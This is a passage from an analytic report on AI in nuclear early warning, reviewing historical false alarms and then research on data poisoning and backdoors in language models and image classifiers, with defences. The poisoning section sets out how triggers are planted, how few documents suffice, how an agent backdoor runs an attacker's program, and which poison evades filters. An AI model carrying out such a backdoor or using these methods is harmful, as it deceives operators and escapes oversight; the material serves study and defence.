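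Human officers and presidents have no experience of nuclear war either, so the shortage of examples does not by itself show that they would judge better than a machine. Scharre's argument also depends on the claim that people respond flexibly to new conditions. An officer can notice and report that a situation makes no sense, and can use knowledge that no one thought to put into a warning system. A general-purpose model might also be able to do this. For either, good performance in exercises is the closest available evidence of good judgment in a nuclear war, but the people who design the exercises have never seen one.

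## The record of false alarms in nuclear warning

Warning crews have often received reports of a nuclear missile attack, all of them false. Five of these false alarms are known well enough to show what was wrong with the data and how people found out. None involved machine learning. The computers followed written rules, and some applied them correctly to bad input.

### Moonrise over Greenland, 1960

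The United States built the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, a chain of giant radars, to detect Soviet missiles coming over the Arctic. Its first site, at Thule in Greenland, began operating around 1 October 1960. In *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, a declassified Air Force study, Ray's summary of the 1957 requirement for the system lists meteors and atmospheric phenomena as sources of false alarms that designers had to reject, but does not mention the moon.

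On 5 October the moon rose in front of the radars, and the display at NORAD in Colorado went to alarm level five, the highest. The beams were strong enough to reflect off the moon and return. Time's *Reaching for the Moon* puts the round trip at 2.6 seconds and reports that the echoes looked just like those from much nearer missiles. A radar calculates distance from the delay between a pulse and its echo. If it sends more pulses before the echo returns, it can match the echo to a later pulse and underestimate the distance.

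However, the computer predicted no impact points, and missiles heading for North America should have had some. NORAD and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, therefore treated the alarm as false, according to Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues in *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*. The timing was wrong too. Thule's radars projected two fans of energy, one above the other, and the moon took 20 minutes to climb from the lower to the upper, about half the entire flight time of an intercontinental missile.

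McManus (1996), a former Thule technician, recalls in his memoir *BMEWS* that the angles and speeds of the moon's echoes did not fit the computer's model of a threat, but that there were so many echoes that they overwhelmed the computer. If he is right, the data already contained what the system needed to reject the moon. His memory is not fully reliable, since he also recalls NORAD shutting the doors of Cheyenne Mountain, a complex that opened only in 1966. Budget cuts also contributed to the false alarm, because they meant that Thule started without a tracking radar, which the original plan had included partly to reduce false alarms.

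Accounts disagree about how alarming the night was. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, writes that the signals indicated a massive attack with 99.9% certainty. Wright also notes that some sources describe a calm check and others near panic. An old press cutting, *4-Minute Nightmare False Signal Hints Attack, Sends U.S. Bombers to Runways*, says the radar reported a single missile. Neither official history mentions the 99.9% figure in its account of the alarm or records how long the crews took to decide.

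Time credits the diagnosis to Brainerd Holmes, an engineer on the project, who worked it out at home after hearing the signals described by telephone. According to McManus, the remedy was to change the receivers' frequency every second and a half when moonrise was due, so that an echo returning after 2.6 seconds arrived on a frequency they had already left. Other false alarms soon followed. Vehicles near the antennas and some maintenance equipment produced signals in only one fan, and NORAD's crews did not overreact to them. Satellites and their fragments crossed both fans, as a missile would, and kept causing alarms until engineers modified the system in July 1961.

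### A test that looked like war, 1979

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a full-scale Soviet attack. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) explains that earlier false warnings had looked odd, but this one had the pattern of an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and missiles. The pattern was convincing because it came from a test scenario, designed to look real, that had got into the live warning computers.

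NORAD used the same computer system for development tests and real warning. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, NORAD had asked for a separate test computer but was refused for lack of funds. NORAD never fully established what had happened. Its commander did not know whether the cause was human error, computer error or both, and engineers could not reproduce the failure.

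*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) forwarded an explanation that Defense Secretary Harold Brown had written for President Carter. NORAD's display showed over 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars that should have seen them were working normally and detected nothing, and the infrared satellites showed no launches. SAC and the Pentagon received some sensor data directly, not through NORAD, and Brown wrote that officers there noticed the discrepancies in less than a minute. Inconsistencies began to emerge at NORAD after about a minute, and a conference of the command posts judged the threat false in under six. By then the alarm had set off a response in which ten fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president on board.

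Brown's timings may be too favourable, because he was reassuring the president about a system his department ran. According to a later posting by the National Security Archive, NORAD had 1,400 missiles on its screens eight minutes into the alarm and concluded that an attack was under way. That is hard to reconcile with Brown's figure of six minutes.

Brown also told Carter that new rules on connecting the test computer had made a recurrence impossible. Four months later, test data passed as real on two consecutive days. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes both cases. On 5 March the computer of a new radar, not yet in service, matched a simulated target to a real one. On 6 March an operator in Australia put a switch in the wrong position and sent test data out as live. Crews recognised both errors quickly, partly because a general was monitoring each test, and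 no forces reacted. NORAD eventually got a separate test facility, which cost $16 million.

### Twos in place of zeros, 1980

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) to the Armed Services Committee, reconstructs what followed. SAC ordered its bomber crews to start their engines, while NORAD reported no sign of a launch. SAC's display cleared and then showed land-based missiles. Then the Pentagon's command centre received its own warning.

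NORAD constantly sent a filler message to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A 46-cent chip in the equipment that assembled the messages failed and began randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s, so 000 could become 002 or 200. The computer that analysed the sensor data was not at fault. NORAD's crew could not see the error because they had no display of what they were sending.

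Hart and Goldwater give three reasons why the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong: the sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers followed no sequence that a real attack would produce, and different posts were receiving different numbers. The Pentagon then called a more senior conference, mainly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. As a standard part of that procedure, the Pacific Command's airborne command post prepared for take-off, and it took off even though NORAD's commander had already confirmed that nothing was coming.

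NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and on 6 June the false alarm happened again. SAC's crews started their engines a second time. Investigators blamed the chip, but Brown later told Carter that NORAD could not make it fail again in tests. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress, attributes the false alarms partly to software that did not check outgoing warnings properly. NORAD added proper checks and replaced the filler message with an ordinary line test.

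A well-known story is probably about the false alarm of 3 June 1980. Robert Gates, who later ran the CIA and the Pentagon, wrote that an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to report 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning the president when the aide called again to say that other warning systems showed no missiles. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates the incident to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. The number 2,200 fits the June fault, which turned zeros into twos.

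Officials disagreed about how dangerous the false alarms were. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the country had not been close to nuclear war in June, and they called starting the bombers' engines a prudent way to protect the aircraft. In testimony four years after its 1981 report, GAO told Congress that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Scott Sagan, a political scientist whose work the National Security Archive summarises, argues that the same errors could have ended worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis. The senators also asked whether crews, who had been good at dismissing bad data, could have recognised a real attack that came just after it.

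### How often crews had to judge

These alarms were rare escalations of a routine process. When a sensor picked up something that might matter, duty officers at the command posts held a missile display conference. If NORAD's commander saw a possible threat, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior officers, and a missile attack conference would have added the president. Hart and Goldwater published counts of these conferences covering 18 months.

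| Type of conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

Officers also held routine conferences when somebody moved or reconfigured a sensor, so not all of these conferences were false alarms. The second row is closer to a count of warnings that needed a judgement about attack. It lists 147 in 18 months, none of which turned out to be an attack. If each threat assessment conference began as one of these warnings, about one in 37 led to such a conference. GAO lists five threat assessment conferences for the same period because it includes the one on 6 June, which the senators leave out.

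Two of the four conferences the senators described involved real objects. In October 1979, a radar on the west coast picked up an old rocket body about to fall out of orbit and reported it as a launch with a predicted impact. In March 1980, the Soviet Union fired four missiles from a submarine in a training exercise, and one at first appeared to be on a path that could end in the United States. GAO wrote that errors like these could recur because no system can cover every exception, but it considered the errors caused by the 1979 test data and the 1980 chip fault preventable.

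The false alarm rate depends on which stage counts as an alarm, so none of these figures gives the kind of rate used in the base-rate calculation. The rate was 78 a year at the duty officers' level, two or three at the senior commanders', and zero at the president's. The counts also omit some errors. NORAD's spokesmen thought computers or communications equipment sent out false information two or three times a year, but nobody had kept records of this before June 1980.

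The famous cases are a selected sample of false alarms. The public learned of a smaller false alert on 28 May 1980 only decades later, when the government declassified a memo about it, and false warnings during the Cuban missile crisis stayed almost unknown for many years. Marshall Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, wrote in 1979 that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them disturbed him. According to GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, a summary of its later testimony, false events continued after the repairs. There are no comparable official counts for the Soviet Union, and there is much less evidence for its two best-known alarms.

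### Sunlight and a research rocket

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning centre south of Moscow received a report from its new Oko satellites that the United States had launched a missile. Reports of four more followed. The satellites viewed the American missile fields at a shallow angle so that a rocket plume would stand out against dark space and reflections from the ground would interfere less. That night, close to the autumn equinox, the sun, high clouds and a satellite lined up so that sunlight reflected off the clouds looked like rocket plumes.

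Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reported a malfunction after several minutes. By his account, he thought that a country starting a nuclear war would fire far more than five missiles, and he distrusted a system that had only recently entered service. Ground radars had not confirmed the launches, but at first it was too early for them to detect missiles from America. Some minutes later they had still detected nothing, which confirmed that the alarm was false. Petrov said afterwards that he had been far from certain. Most of the story comes from interviews he gave years later, and it is unclear what his superiors would have done if he had passed the warning on as real.

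On 25 January 1995 a Russian radar detected a rocket rising off the Norwegian coast. It was a Black Brant XII, a four-stage research rocket launched to study the northern lights. It was larger than earlier research rockets launched from Norway, and on radar it resembled an American submarine-launched missile. A single such missile could have been the start of an attack, meant to blind Russia's radars with a high-altitude explosion.

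The radar measured a real object more or less correctly. Norway had notified Russia of the launch in writing weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crew. The alert reached Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Radar tracking then showed that the rocket was heading away from Russia, and the alarm ended within about ten minutes of the launch. Some specialists doubt that Yeltsin ever seriously considered a strike, so the case is better evidence of a failure to pass on information than of how close Russia came to launching.

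### The KGB's estimate of nuclear danger

All five alarms involved detecting launches or relaying reports of them. The nearest precedent for using a computer to judge whether an attack is being prepared is VRYAN, a model that the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, used in the early 1980s. Its name came from the Russian for "sudden nuclear missile attack". It reportedly combined some 40,000 weighted items of military, economic and political data into a comparison of Soviet and American strength, with the United States fixed at 100. Soviet leaders feared that the United States might strike first if its lead grew large enough, so a falling Soviet score counted as growing danger.

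Analysts had to choose the weights by judgement, because there were no past nuclear attacks to fit them to. A collection campaign, usually called RYAN, ran alongside the model. Headquarters sent KGB stations abroad lists of possible signs of preparation for war, such as lights burning late in ministries or unusual drives for blood donors. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London secretly working for Britain, later said that many officers did not believe an attack was coming but reported alarming signs because headquarters had asked for them. He said headquarters took the reports as confirmation and asked for more.

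An invented example shows why the fault is in the data as well as the people. Suppose each sign on a list appears by chance in three weeks out of ten. Officers who watch for ten signs will report about three in an ordinary week. If headquarters gets worried and extends the list to 100, they will report about 30. A model that adds up the reports will show a tenfold rise in danger although nothing has changed in the other country. To correct for this, analysts would need to know how often each sign appears in peacetime, which means collecting reports of uneventful weeks as carefully as reports of alarming ones.

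A learning system for indications and warning could inherit the same problem, although VRYAN itself was not a learning system. Its live data would come from agencies that look hardest where they already expect trouble. It could also learn the problem from its training data, if that included old reports that officers wrote to satisfy headquarters.

### Whether a learning system would have done better

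The Oko alarm is probably the strongest case for a learning system. Telling sunlit cloud from a rocket plume is a pattern-recognition task with reliable labels. A classifier trained on several years of images, including some from around the equinoxes, might well have rejected the five false launches. But the satellites were new, and the few images available for training by 1983 might not have included that alignment of sun, cloud and satellite.

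At Thule the shortage would have been worse. The radar was the first of its kind and had been running for only a few days, so the training data could hardly have included any moon echoes. A classifier might still have rejected the moon echoes because of their speed and angle, if McManus remembers the data correctly. It could also have mistaken the moon for a missile, as the hypothetical satellite classifier did with unusually bright cloud. Software that detects unfamiliar inputs would have helped if it reported them as "unknown" rather than "attack".

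A better classifier of attack patterns would have made no difference in 1979, or might even have assigned more confidence to the wrong answer. The test scenario imitated an attack well, and a system trained on simulated attacks would have learned from similar material. The crews exposed the error by comparing the display with the raw sensor data, which needs no machine learning. The same comparison exposed the chip fault in 1980. That error arose after the analysis was finished, so better analysis software at NORAD could not have prevented it. SAC made the comparison a rule that summer, requiring its duty officer, under most conditions, to check NORAD's warning against the direct sensor feeds before alerting the bombers.

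In 1995, the information needed to identify the rocket was in a letter announcing its launch. A machine learning system with access only to radar data would not have had that information, however well trained. One that also received launch notices could have matched the rocket to the announcement, but so could a simple database, and either would have depended on somebody in Moscow forwarding the notice.

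People also used knowledge that nobody had put into the computers. Petrov expected a nuclear war to begin with more than a few missiles, and Holmes realised over the telephone that the radar beams could reach the moon. A modern general-purpose model might have either piece of knowledge. But Petrov's reasoning was not a reliable rule, because an attack could begin with a few missiles. The Russians who took a single rocket seriously in 1995 were considering that possibility.

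Learning systems look most useful for routine work. NORAD's officers held over 3,700 routine conferences in 18 months, and detections like the ones that prompted them would provide many labelled examples of harmless events. Software that filtered out most of these events would save the crews a lot of effort, but would also give them less practice. In 1979 NORAD's crews had to judge a possible threat about every five days. If they had to do so only once in several years, the officers who received the next false alarm would have little experience of doubting one.

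## Experiments on corrupted training data

Data poisoning deliberately makes a learning system go wrong by corrupting its training data, whereas the false alarms of 1960 to 1995 were unintentional. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of attacks and safeguards, describes attacks with two aims. Some reduce a model's overall performance, for instance by swapping labels. Others plant a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. The model otherwise performs normally, so it passes ordinary tests.

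### How poison gets in

The invented satellite classifier can show the mechanism. Suppose it receives a third input, m, which is 1 if a bright spot flickers in one particular rhythm and 0 if it does not:

z = brightness + 2 × speed − 7 + d × m.

Nothing in the genuine training data flickers this way, so m is always 0 and training leaves d at 0. An attacker then adds 50 recordings of flickering launches labeled "not a launch". The genuine launches keep the other numbers roughly unchanged, so training fits the new examples mainly by making d strongly negative, say −8. A normal rocket with brightness 5 and speed 3 still scores 0.98. The same rocket with the flicker gets z = −4 and a score of 0.02, and no alarm sounds. The test results remain as good as before because none of the 1,000 test events include the flicker.

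Attackers can target modern systems at more points than older ones. They can target pre-training, the broad first stage of training that produces a general-purpose base model, or fine-tuning, which later adapts that model to a particular job. They can also target the documents that many systems look up when answering and the updates that most systems receive.

| Stage | What an attacker would change | Who might have access |
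|---|---|---|
| Collection | What sensors or web crawlers record | A rival staging events, or anyone who can post online |
| Labelling | The answer attached to an example | Analysts and contractors |
| Pre-training | The general collection behind a base model | Anyone whose text a crawler picks up |
| Fine-tuning | The examples of the specific job | Data suppliers, contractors, insiders |
| Retrieval | Documents the finished system looks up | Publishers of open sources, insiders |
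| Updates | New examples, or a replacement model | All of these, and the software's supplier |

A small amount of poisoned data can corrupt a model during fine-tuning. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 taught them to refuse harmful requests. Poisoning 2% of the refusals, or 90 examples, made a model comply with over 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger, and with almost none that did not. Attacks on retrieval don't require any training. According to *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), another survey, researchers have achieved high success rates by planting a very small number of entries in the database that a model consults.

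### The 250-document study

Pre-training used to look much harder to attack because earlier experiments assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models process), this means 260 million poisoned tokens. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a fixed number of poisoned documents would be enough, regardless of the size of the dataset. The study was a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre for AI.

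The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers, from scratch. Each model got about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that uses computing power efficiently. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text at random places. They also trained the two smallest models on half and on twice the usual amount of text. Using three random seeds for each combination produced 72 models in total.

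The planted behaviour was harmless. Each poisoned document began as ordinary text, continued with a trigger phrase and ended in gibberish, so a model that learned the link would produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared in its input. Anthropic says this behaviour is easy to measure and, unlike many others, can be measured immediately after pre-training. The researchers gave each model 300 passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of its output, a measure of how unpredictable the text is. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

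The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at all four model sizes, and perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect it. The four models behaved almost identically with 500 poisoned documents. Their results varied more with 250, and the backdoor appeared latest and weakest in the smallest model.

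Clean data probably gives so little protection because it never contains the trigger, just as the peacetime data in the cyberattack example never contained a war. But the same parameters in a real network serve many purposes, so clean training does have some effect. When Souly and colleagues gave an existing model a different backdoor, which made it switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

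The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, and varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The attack's success depended largely on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their percentage of the data.

The study made models produce gibberish, which is far from a corrupted threat assessment. Gibberish is about the simplest behaviour to plant and the easiest for an officer to notice. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the pre-training backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. Nobody knows whether 250 documents would be enough for models much larger than 13 billion parameters, or for subtler behaviour. Anthropic also points out that attackers' main difficulty has always been getting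 any document into the training data, rather than the number of documents needed, since someone who could guarantee a place for one web page could make the page longer.

### Later experiments with language models

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues took up two of these open questions. They pre-trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that does jobs by issuing commands to a computer. The poisoned text was meant to create a backdoor that would make the agent download and run a program from an attacker's server.

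The backdoor survived. One of its triggers was an ordinary-looking file path that contained a company's name. With this trigger, the largest model issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. Without a trigger, the models issued the command in at most 0.06% of attempts, and they did as well as clean models on tests of general ability.

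The 92.7% figure comes from a test that gave the system 32 chances to fail. A warning system that assessed one event once would fail less often, although an analyst who consults a tool all day gives a backdoor many chances. The attack also used about 500,000 documents, or 0.1% of the data, far more than the attack with 250 documents. A second trigger, a string of rare characters, worked on only 10.5% of prompts, averaged over three training runs with all 500,000 documents. One of those runs reached 20%, another case of random seeds producing models that differ in ways ordinary tests do not reveal. With 2,500 documents, the second trigger worked on 1.4% of prompts in a single training run.

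With the file-path trigger, poisoned documents that stated the rule in prose, for example in a technical note, achieved 92.7%, compared with only 3.2% for documents that demonstrated the behaviour in sample conversations. Ordinary prose is also much harder to filter out than sample conversations.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied whether an attacker could get text into the training data by posting comments on other people's web pages. The other experiments took this step for granted. In a sample of about 182,000 crawled pages, 3.4% had comments. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived the extraction of text from the page, and 5.5% of those survived the filters that developers use to remove poor material. Multiplying these three rates gives 0.13%, so an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000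 pages to get 250 documents through, which is feasible with automated posting. Graf and colleagues used copies of pages rather than real sites, whose defences against automated comments might lower the success rate.

They also measured the effect of planted opinions, such as a preference for Boeing over Airbus. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, poisoning 0.1% of the data raised the share of answers that favoured the attacker's choice from 52.5% to 71.5%. After fine-tuning on clean data, 2.6 points of that rise remained, compared with 7.4 points in the smallest model. So as models grew, fine-tuning removed more of the poisoning's effect, whereas Hu and colleagues found that the backdoor got stronger.

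These results are compatible because one team planted a general preference and the other planted a rule tied to a trigger. Clean fine-tuning data contains many ordinary questions, which can shift a general preference, but few or no examples of the trigger, so the training has little chance to correct the rule. The teams also used different poisoned data, later training and measures of success, and neither tested a model near the size of today's leading systems. For nuclear decision support, a rule tied to a rare condition is more worrying than a general preference, since a crisis is itself rare.

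The choice of poisoned examples also affects whether an attack succeeds. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) kept the model, the clean data and the number of poisoned examples fixed, and changed only which examples they used. The attack's success rate ranged from 3% to 80%. Their search method beat the best existing selection methods by 30 percentage points on average. Most experiments pick poisoned examples at random, so a defender who relies on those experiments may badly underestimate an attacker who searches for effective examples. However, the search took a few hundred trial runs, and an outsider who cannot imitate a secret system would learn less from such trials.

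### Satellite images, radar and alerts

Experiments on images are closer to the sensors of the warning chain. The survey *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* (2022) traces the backdoor to work by Gu and colleagues and describes its spread to classifiers of satellite images. A person checking the training images might see the trigger, so Dräger and colleagues, in *Backdoor Attacks for Remote Sensing Data with Wavelet Transform* (2022), removed its fine detail before blending it into the picture. The survey shows the method used on software that labels each part of an aerial image.

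Researchers have done similar work with synthetic aperture radar, which produces images through cloud and at night. They looked for a trigger of faint noise that was both effective and invisible, but had to trade one against the other. Others have attacked radar systems that recognise human movements, using a trigger in the physical scene instead of edited pixels. The same survey describes a road-sign classifier that classified a stop sign with a sticker on it as a 100 km/h speed limit.

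A physical trigger suits a military adversary, who controls the appearance of its own launchers but cannot easily edit a satellite's data stream. The adversary would still have to poison the training data first. The satellite image experiments used detailed pictures, such as land-use scenes. A distant rocket appears to an infrared warning satellite as a small bright spot, which leaves less room for a hidden pattern, though a rhythm of brightness like the hypothetical flicker might work. No public experiment has tested this kind of attack on missile-warning data.

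*On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers poisoned a language model that sorts computer security alerts, causing it to misclassify them. This task resembles the work of NORAD's duty officers. Software that filters routine detections before an officer sees them would have the same weakness, and the officer would have no chance to question an alert it wrongly dismissed.

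### The Pravda network

The best-known claim of contamination outside the laboratory concerns the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, estimated in early 2025 that the network published at least 3.6 million articles a year. The sites have few human readers, and the project suggested that they might instead be meant for the crawlers that collect text for language models.

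NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots in March 2025. It presented each chatbot with 15 false claims that the network had spread, phrasing each claim in three ways: as a neutral question, a leading question and a request from someone who wanted to spread it. The chatbots repeated the falsehood in about a third of the 450 answers and debunked it in just under half.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues got much lower figures in a study for the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review* that August. They tested four chatbots and found that 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites. They objected that NewsGuard had not published all its prompts and that some seemed designed to draw out false answers. They thought chatbots cite the network mainly on obscure topics with little reliable material, and saw no good evidence of successful manipulation.

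The two percentages measure different things. NewsGuard chose claims that it knew the network had promoted and included hostile prompts, so its figure is closer to a worst case. Neither test could distinguish what a chatbot had learned in training from what it had just found on the web. A chatbot that links to a Pravda article has probably retrieved it, and its operator could block the site the same day. Graf and colleagues' findings also suggest that planted opinions have only a slight effect on a finished model, although the models they tested were small.

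Obscure topics are still a problem for warning analysts. An analyst might ask about rail traffic near a provincial garrison. Only a handful of web pages in any language cover that subject, and a rival could write most of them.

### Secret data and isolated networks

Nuclear forces use secret data rather than comments from the open web. Their networks are separate from the internet, and the people who handle the data hold security clearances. It is therefore reasonable to ask how any of these attacks would reach them.

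Much of this objection holds for launch detection. If a government trains a small classifier from scratch on recordings from its own satellites, outsiders can't corrupt the training data by posting material online for a crawler to collect. The objection is weaker for indications-and-warning analysis and for advice, where the natural tool is a large language model. Few governments would pre-train one themselves. They would buy or license a base model already trained on the public web, and any backdoor in its parameters would enter the isolated network with the model.

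Isolating a system from outside networks would still stop some attacks. The command in the experiment by Hu and colleagues has to reach an outside server, so it would not work on a closed network, but a backdoor that changed an assessment from "probable" to "unlikely" would need no connection. The attacker would also have to get the trigger into secret inputs. That is difficult with a string of rare characters, but much easier with something that would appear in them anyway, such as the name of a missile brigade.

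A model's supply chain gives other people access to its data and training. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024) distinguishes attackers who can only alter the data from those who run outsourced training and can also change the training procedure. A defence ministry that buys a finished model may depend on the base model's developer, the firm that fine-tuned it and whoever supplied the examples, and it may never see the training data. Souly and colleagues note that outside contractors often gather fine-tuning data and that an adversary could infiltrate them, but that researchers know less about how practical this would be.

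Clearances and air gaps have failed before. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, reached isolated control computers at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, probably on removable drives. An insider who labels training data would need much less skill than the makers of Stuxnet, because he would only have to mislabel a few dozen records. He could claim that any one of them was a mistake.

If the success of a poisoning attack depends on the absolute number of poisoned examples, an attacker gains little from the fact that a nuclear data set has thousands of records rather than billions. The small size does help defenders, because people can check that many records by hand. A ministry could have two officers check every label independently, which no developer could do for 260 billion tokens.

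The hardest form of data corruption to prevent requires no access to the adversary's systems, because a rival can change what the adversary's sensors record in peacetime by changing its own behavior. Suppose mobile missile launchers leave their bases in 1% of peaceful weeks and, in the simulations used for training, in 90% of the weeks before an attack. A sighting then multiplies the odds of an attack by 90. If the rival sends its launchers out in 10% of peaceful weeks for several years, and engineers retrain the model on data from those years, a sighting multiplies the odds by only 9, even though all the records are authentic and correctly labeled.

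The system in this example has made no mistake, because dispersal has become weaker evidence and a human analyst would have to draw the same conclusion. Armies deceived each other in this way long before computers. Egypt held repeated exercises near the Suez Canal before its attack in October 1973, and Israeli intelligence took the final build-up for another exercise.

A learning system is more vulnerable than an analyst when it picks up a cue that nobody thought to question. If a rival always used a certain pattern of radio traffic during exercises, a model might learn to treat that pattern as harmless. The rival could then transmit it during a real mobilisation. This would amount to a backdoor with a real-world trigger, planted without falsifying any training data. The attack would be demanding, since the rival would have to run the exercises for years without knowing what the model had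 learned. No public experiment has tested this kind of attack.

### Finding and removing poison

Defenders can act before, during or after training. The most obvious defense is to filter the data before training, but if an attack needs only a fixed number of documents, the filter must catch nearly all the poison. If a filter removed 90% of the poisoned documents, an attacker who needed 250 to get through would plant 2,500. Filters that look for odd text would also miss the plain prose that Hu and colleagues found most effective as poison. Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training. Graf and colleagues found that this removed gibberish and other crude poison but preserved about two-thirds of false claims, because a faithful rewrite keeps the meaning.

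Later training on clean data has had mixed results. It removed most of the planted opinions in larger models and gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. It did not weaken the file-path backdoor, which had a success rate of 92.0% after the first stage of later training and 92.7% after the last. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) reports that training a step-by-step reasoning model on 10,000 examples of correct and incorrect mathematics left the attack working more than half the time and made the model worse at its intended tasks.

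Testing the finished model takes little effort, but ordinary tests find only the cruder kind of poisoning. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how a model's general quality falls as the poisoned share of its data, ε, rises. The damage roughly follows C × ε^a, where C and a depend on the model and its training. In a mathematically smooth model, a would be 2, so cutting the poisoned share to a tenth would cut the damage to a hundredth. The real models they tested had exponents that were not whole numbers, which the smooth theory cannot explain. In both cases, a small enough share of poisoned data barely affects general quality, yet it may be enough to create a backdoor.

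A tester who knows a backdoor's trigger can find the backdoor at once, but one who doesn't can still examine the model's internal activity. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), MacDiarmid and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of language models in which they had planted backdoors. The classifier detected almost perfectly when a model was about to misbehave. The researchers cautioned that misbehaviour that arose in another way might not leave such a clear signal.

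Hu and colleagues trust checking what an agent does more than cleaning its data. A computer can block a forbidden command whatever prompted it. Blocking is less useful in decision support, where the harmful output would be a plausible sentence or a low score. Launch detection could use a partial equivalent, a simple rule about brightness and speed that runs beside the learning system. The rule would still detect the flickering rocket, because training data cannot change a written rule. Nobody can write such a rule for hostile intent. Comparing two models would help only if at least one had not been trained on the poisoned pages.

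Anthropic describes poisoning as "somewhat defense-favored", because attackers must commit first and defenders can then examine both the data and the model. This argument is sound for a defender who has the data and time to examine it, but a ministry that receives a finished model from a supplier can examine only the model. For that ministry, a record of where each piece of training data came from and who handled it would be more useful than another round of testing.

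### Old vulnerability or new danger

The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (2026) draws on interviews, a workshop and scenario exercises. It lists poisoned data and deceived sensors among the ways to attack military AI. It concludes that military AI creates no vulnerabilities that differ in kind from existing cyber risks, but predicts larger consequences once commanders depend on such systems. The workshop's findings suggest that people are the weakest element because they are susceptible to phishing and bias. The report recommends that NATO diversify its early-warning systems and maintain and rehearse backup ways of passing on information.

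*Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a RAND Europe study for the British Foreign Office, examines how attacks on military AI may affect credibility, escalation, trust and attribution. It argues that proposals for governing military AI rarely address the disruption of these systems.

The two studies disagree mainly about how far to treat data poisoning as a separate problem, and less about the technology. The Atlantic Council has a good case that the problem is not new, since a bribed analyst could always falsify a report. But poisoning presents a practical difficulty for whoever has to certify a system. An engineer can in principle find malicious code by reading the program, but can't detect poisoning this way because it doesn't add any malicious code.

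The Atlantic Council also holds that escalation will depend on effects on the ground rather than on whether a system uses AI. This fits a drone attack better than a backdoor in warning software, which might have no visible effect for years. A government that discovered a backdoor during a crisis would have to guess whether a rival had planted it for espionage or to hide a first strike. The apparent backdoor might also be an ordinary failure, which the Atlantic Council itself warns will be hard to distinguish from foreign interference in complex AI systems. NORAD could not establish what had gone wrong after the false alarms of 1979, even though engineers had written the system's rules themselves.

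Even an unfounded suspicion of poisoning could do harm. Officers who believed that a rival had poisoned their software might dismiss a true warning or rely on a single remaining sensor. A rival could try to create that belief simply by planting a rumour. The defenders could rebut the rumour only if they had kept good enough records to show that their data were sound.

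## Experiments on inputs that differ from the training data

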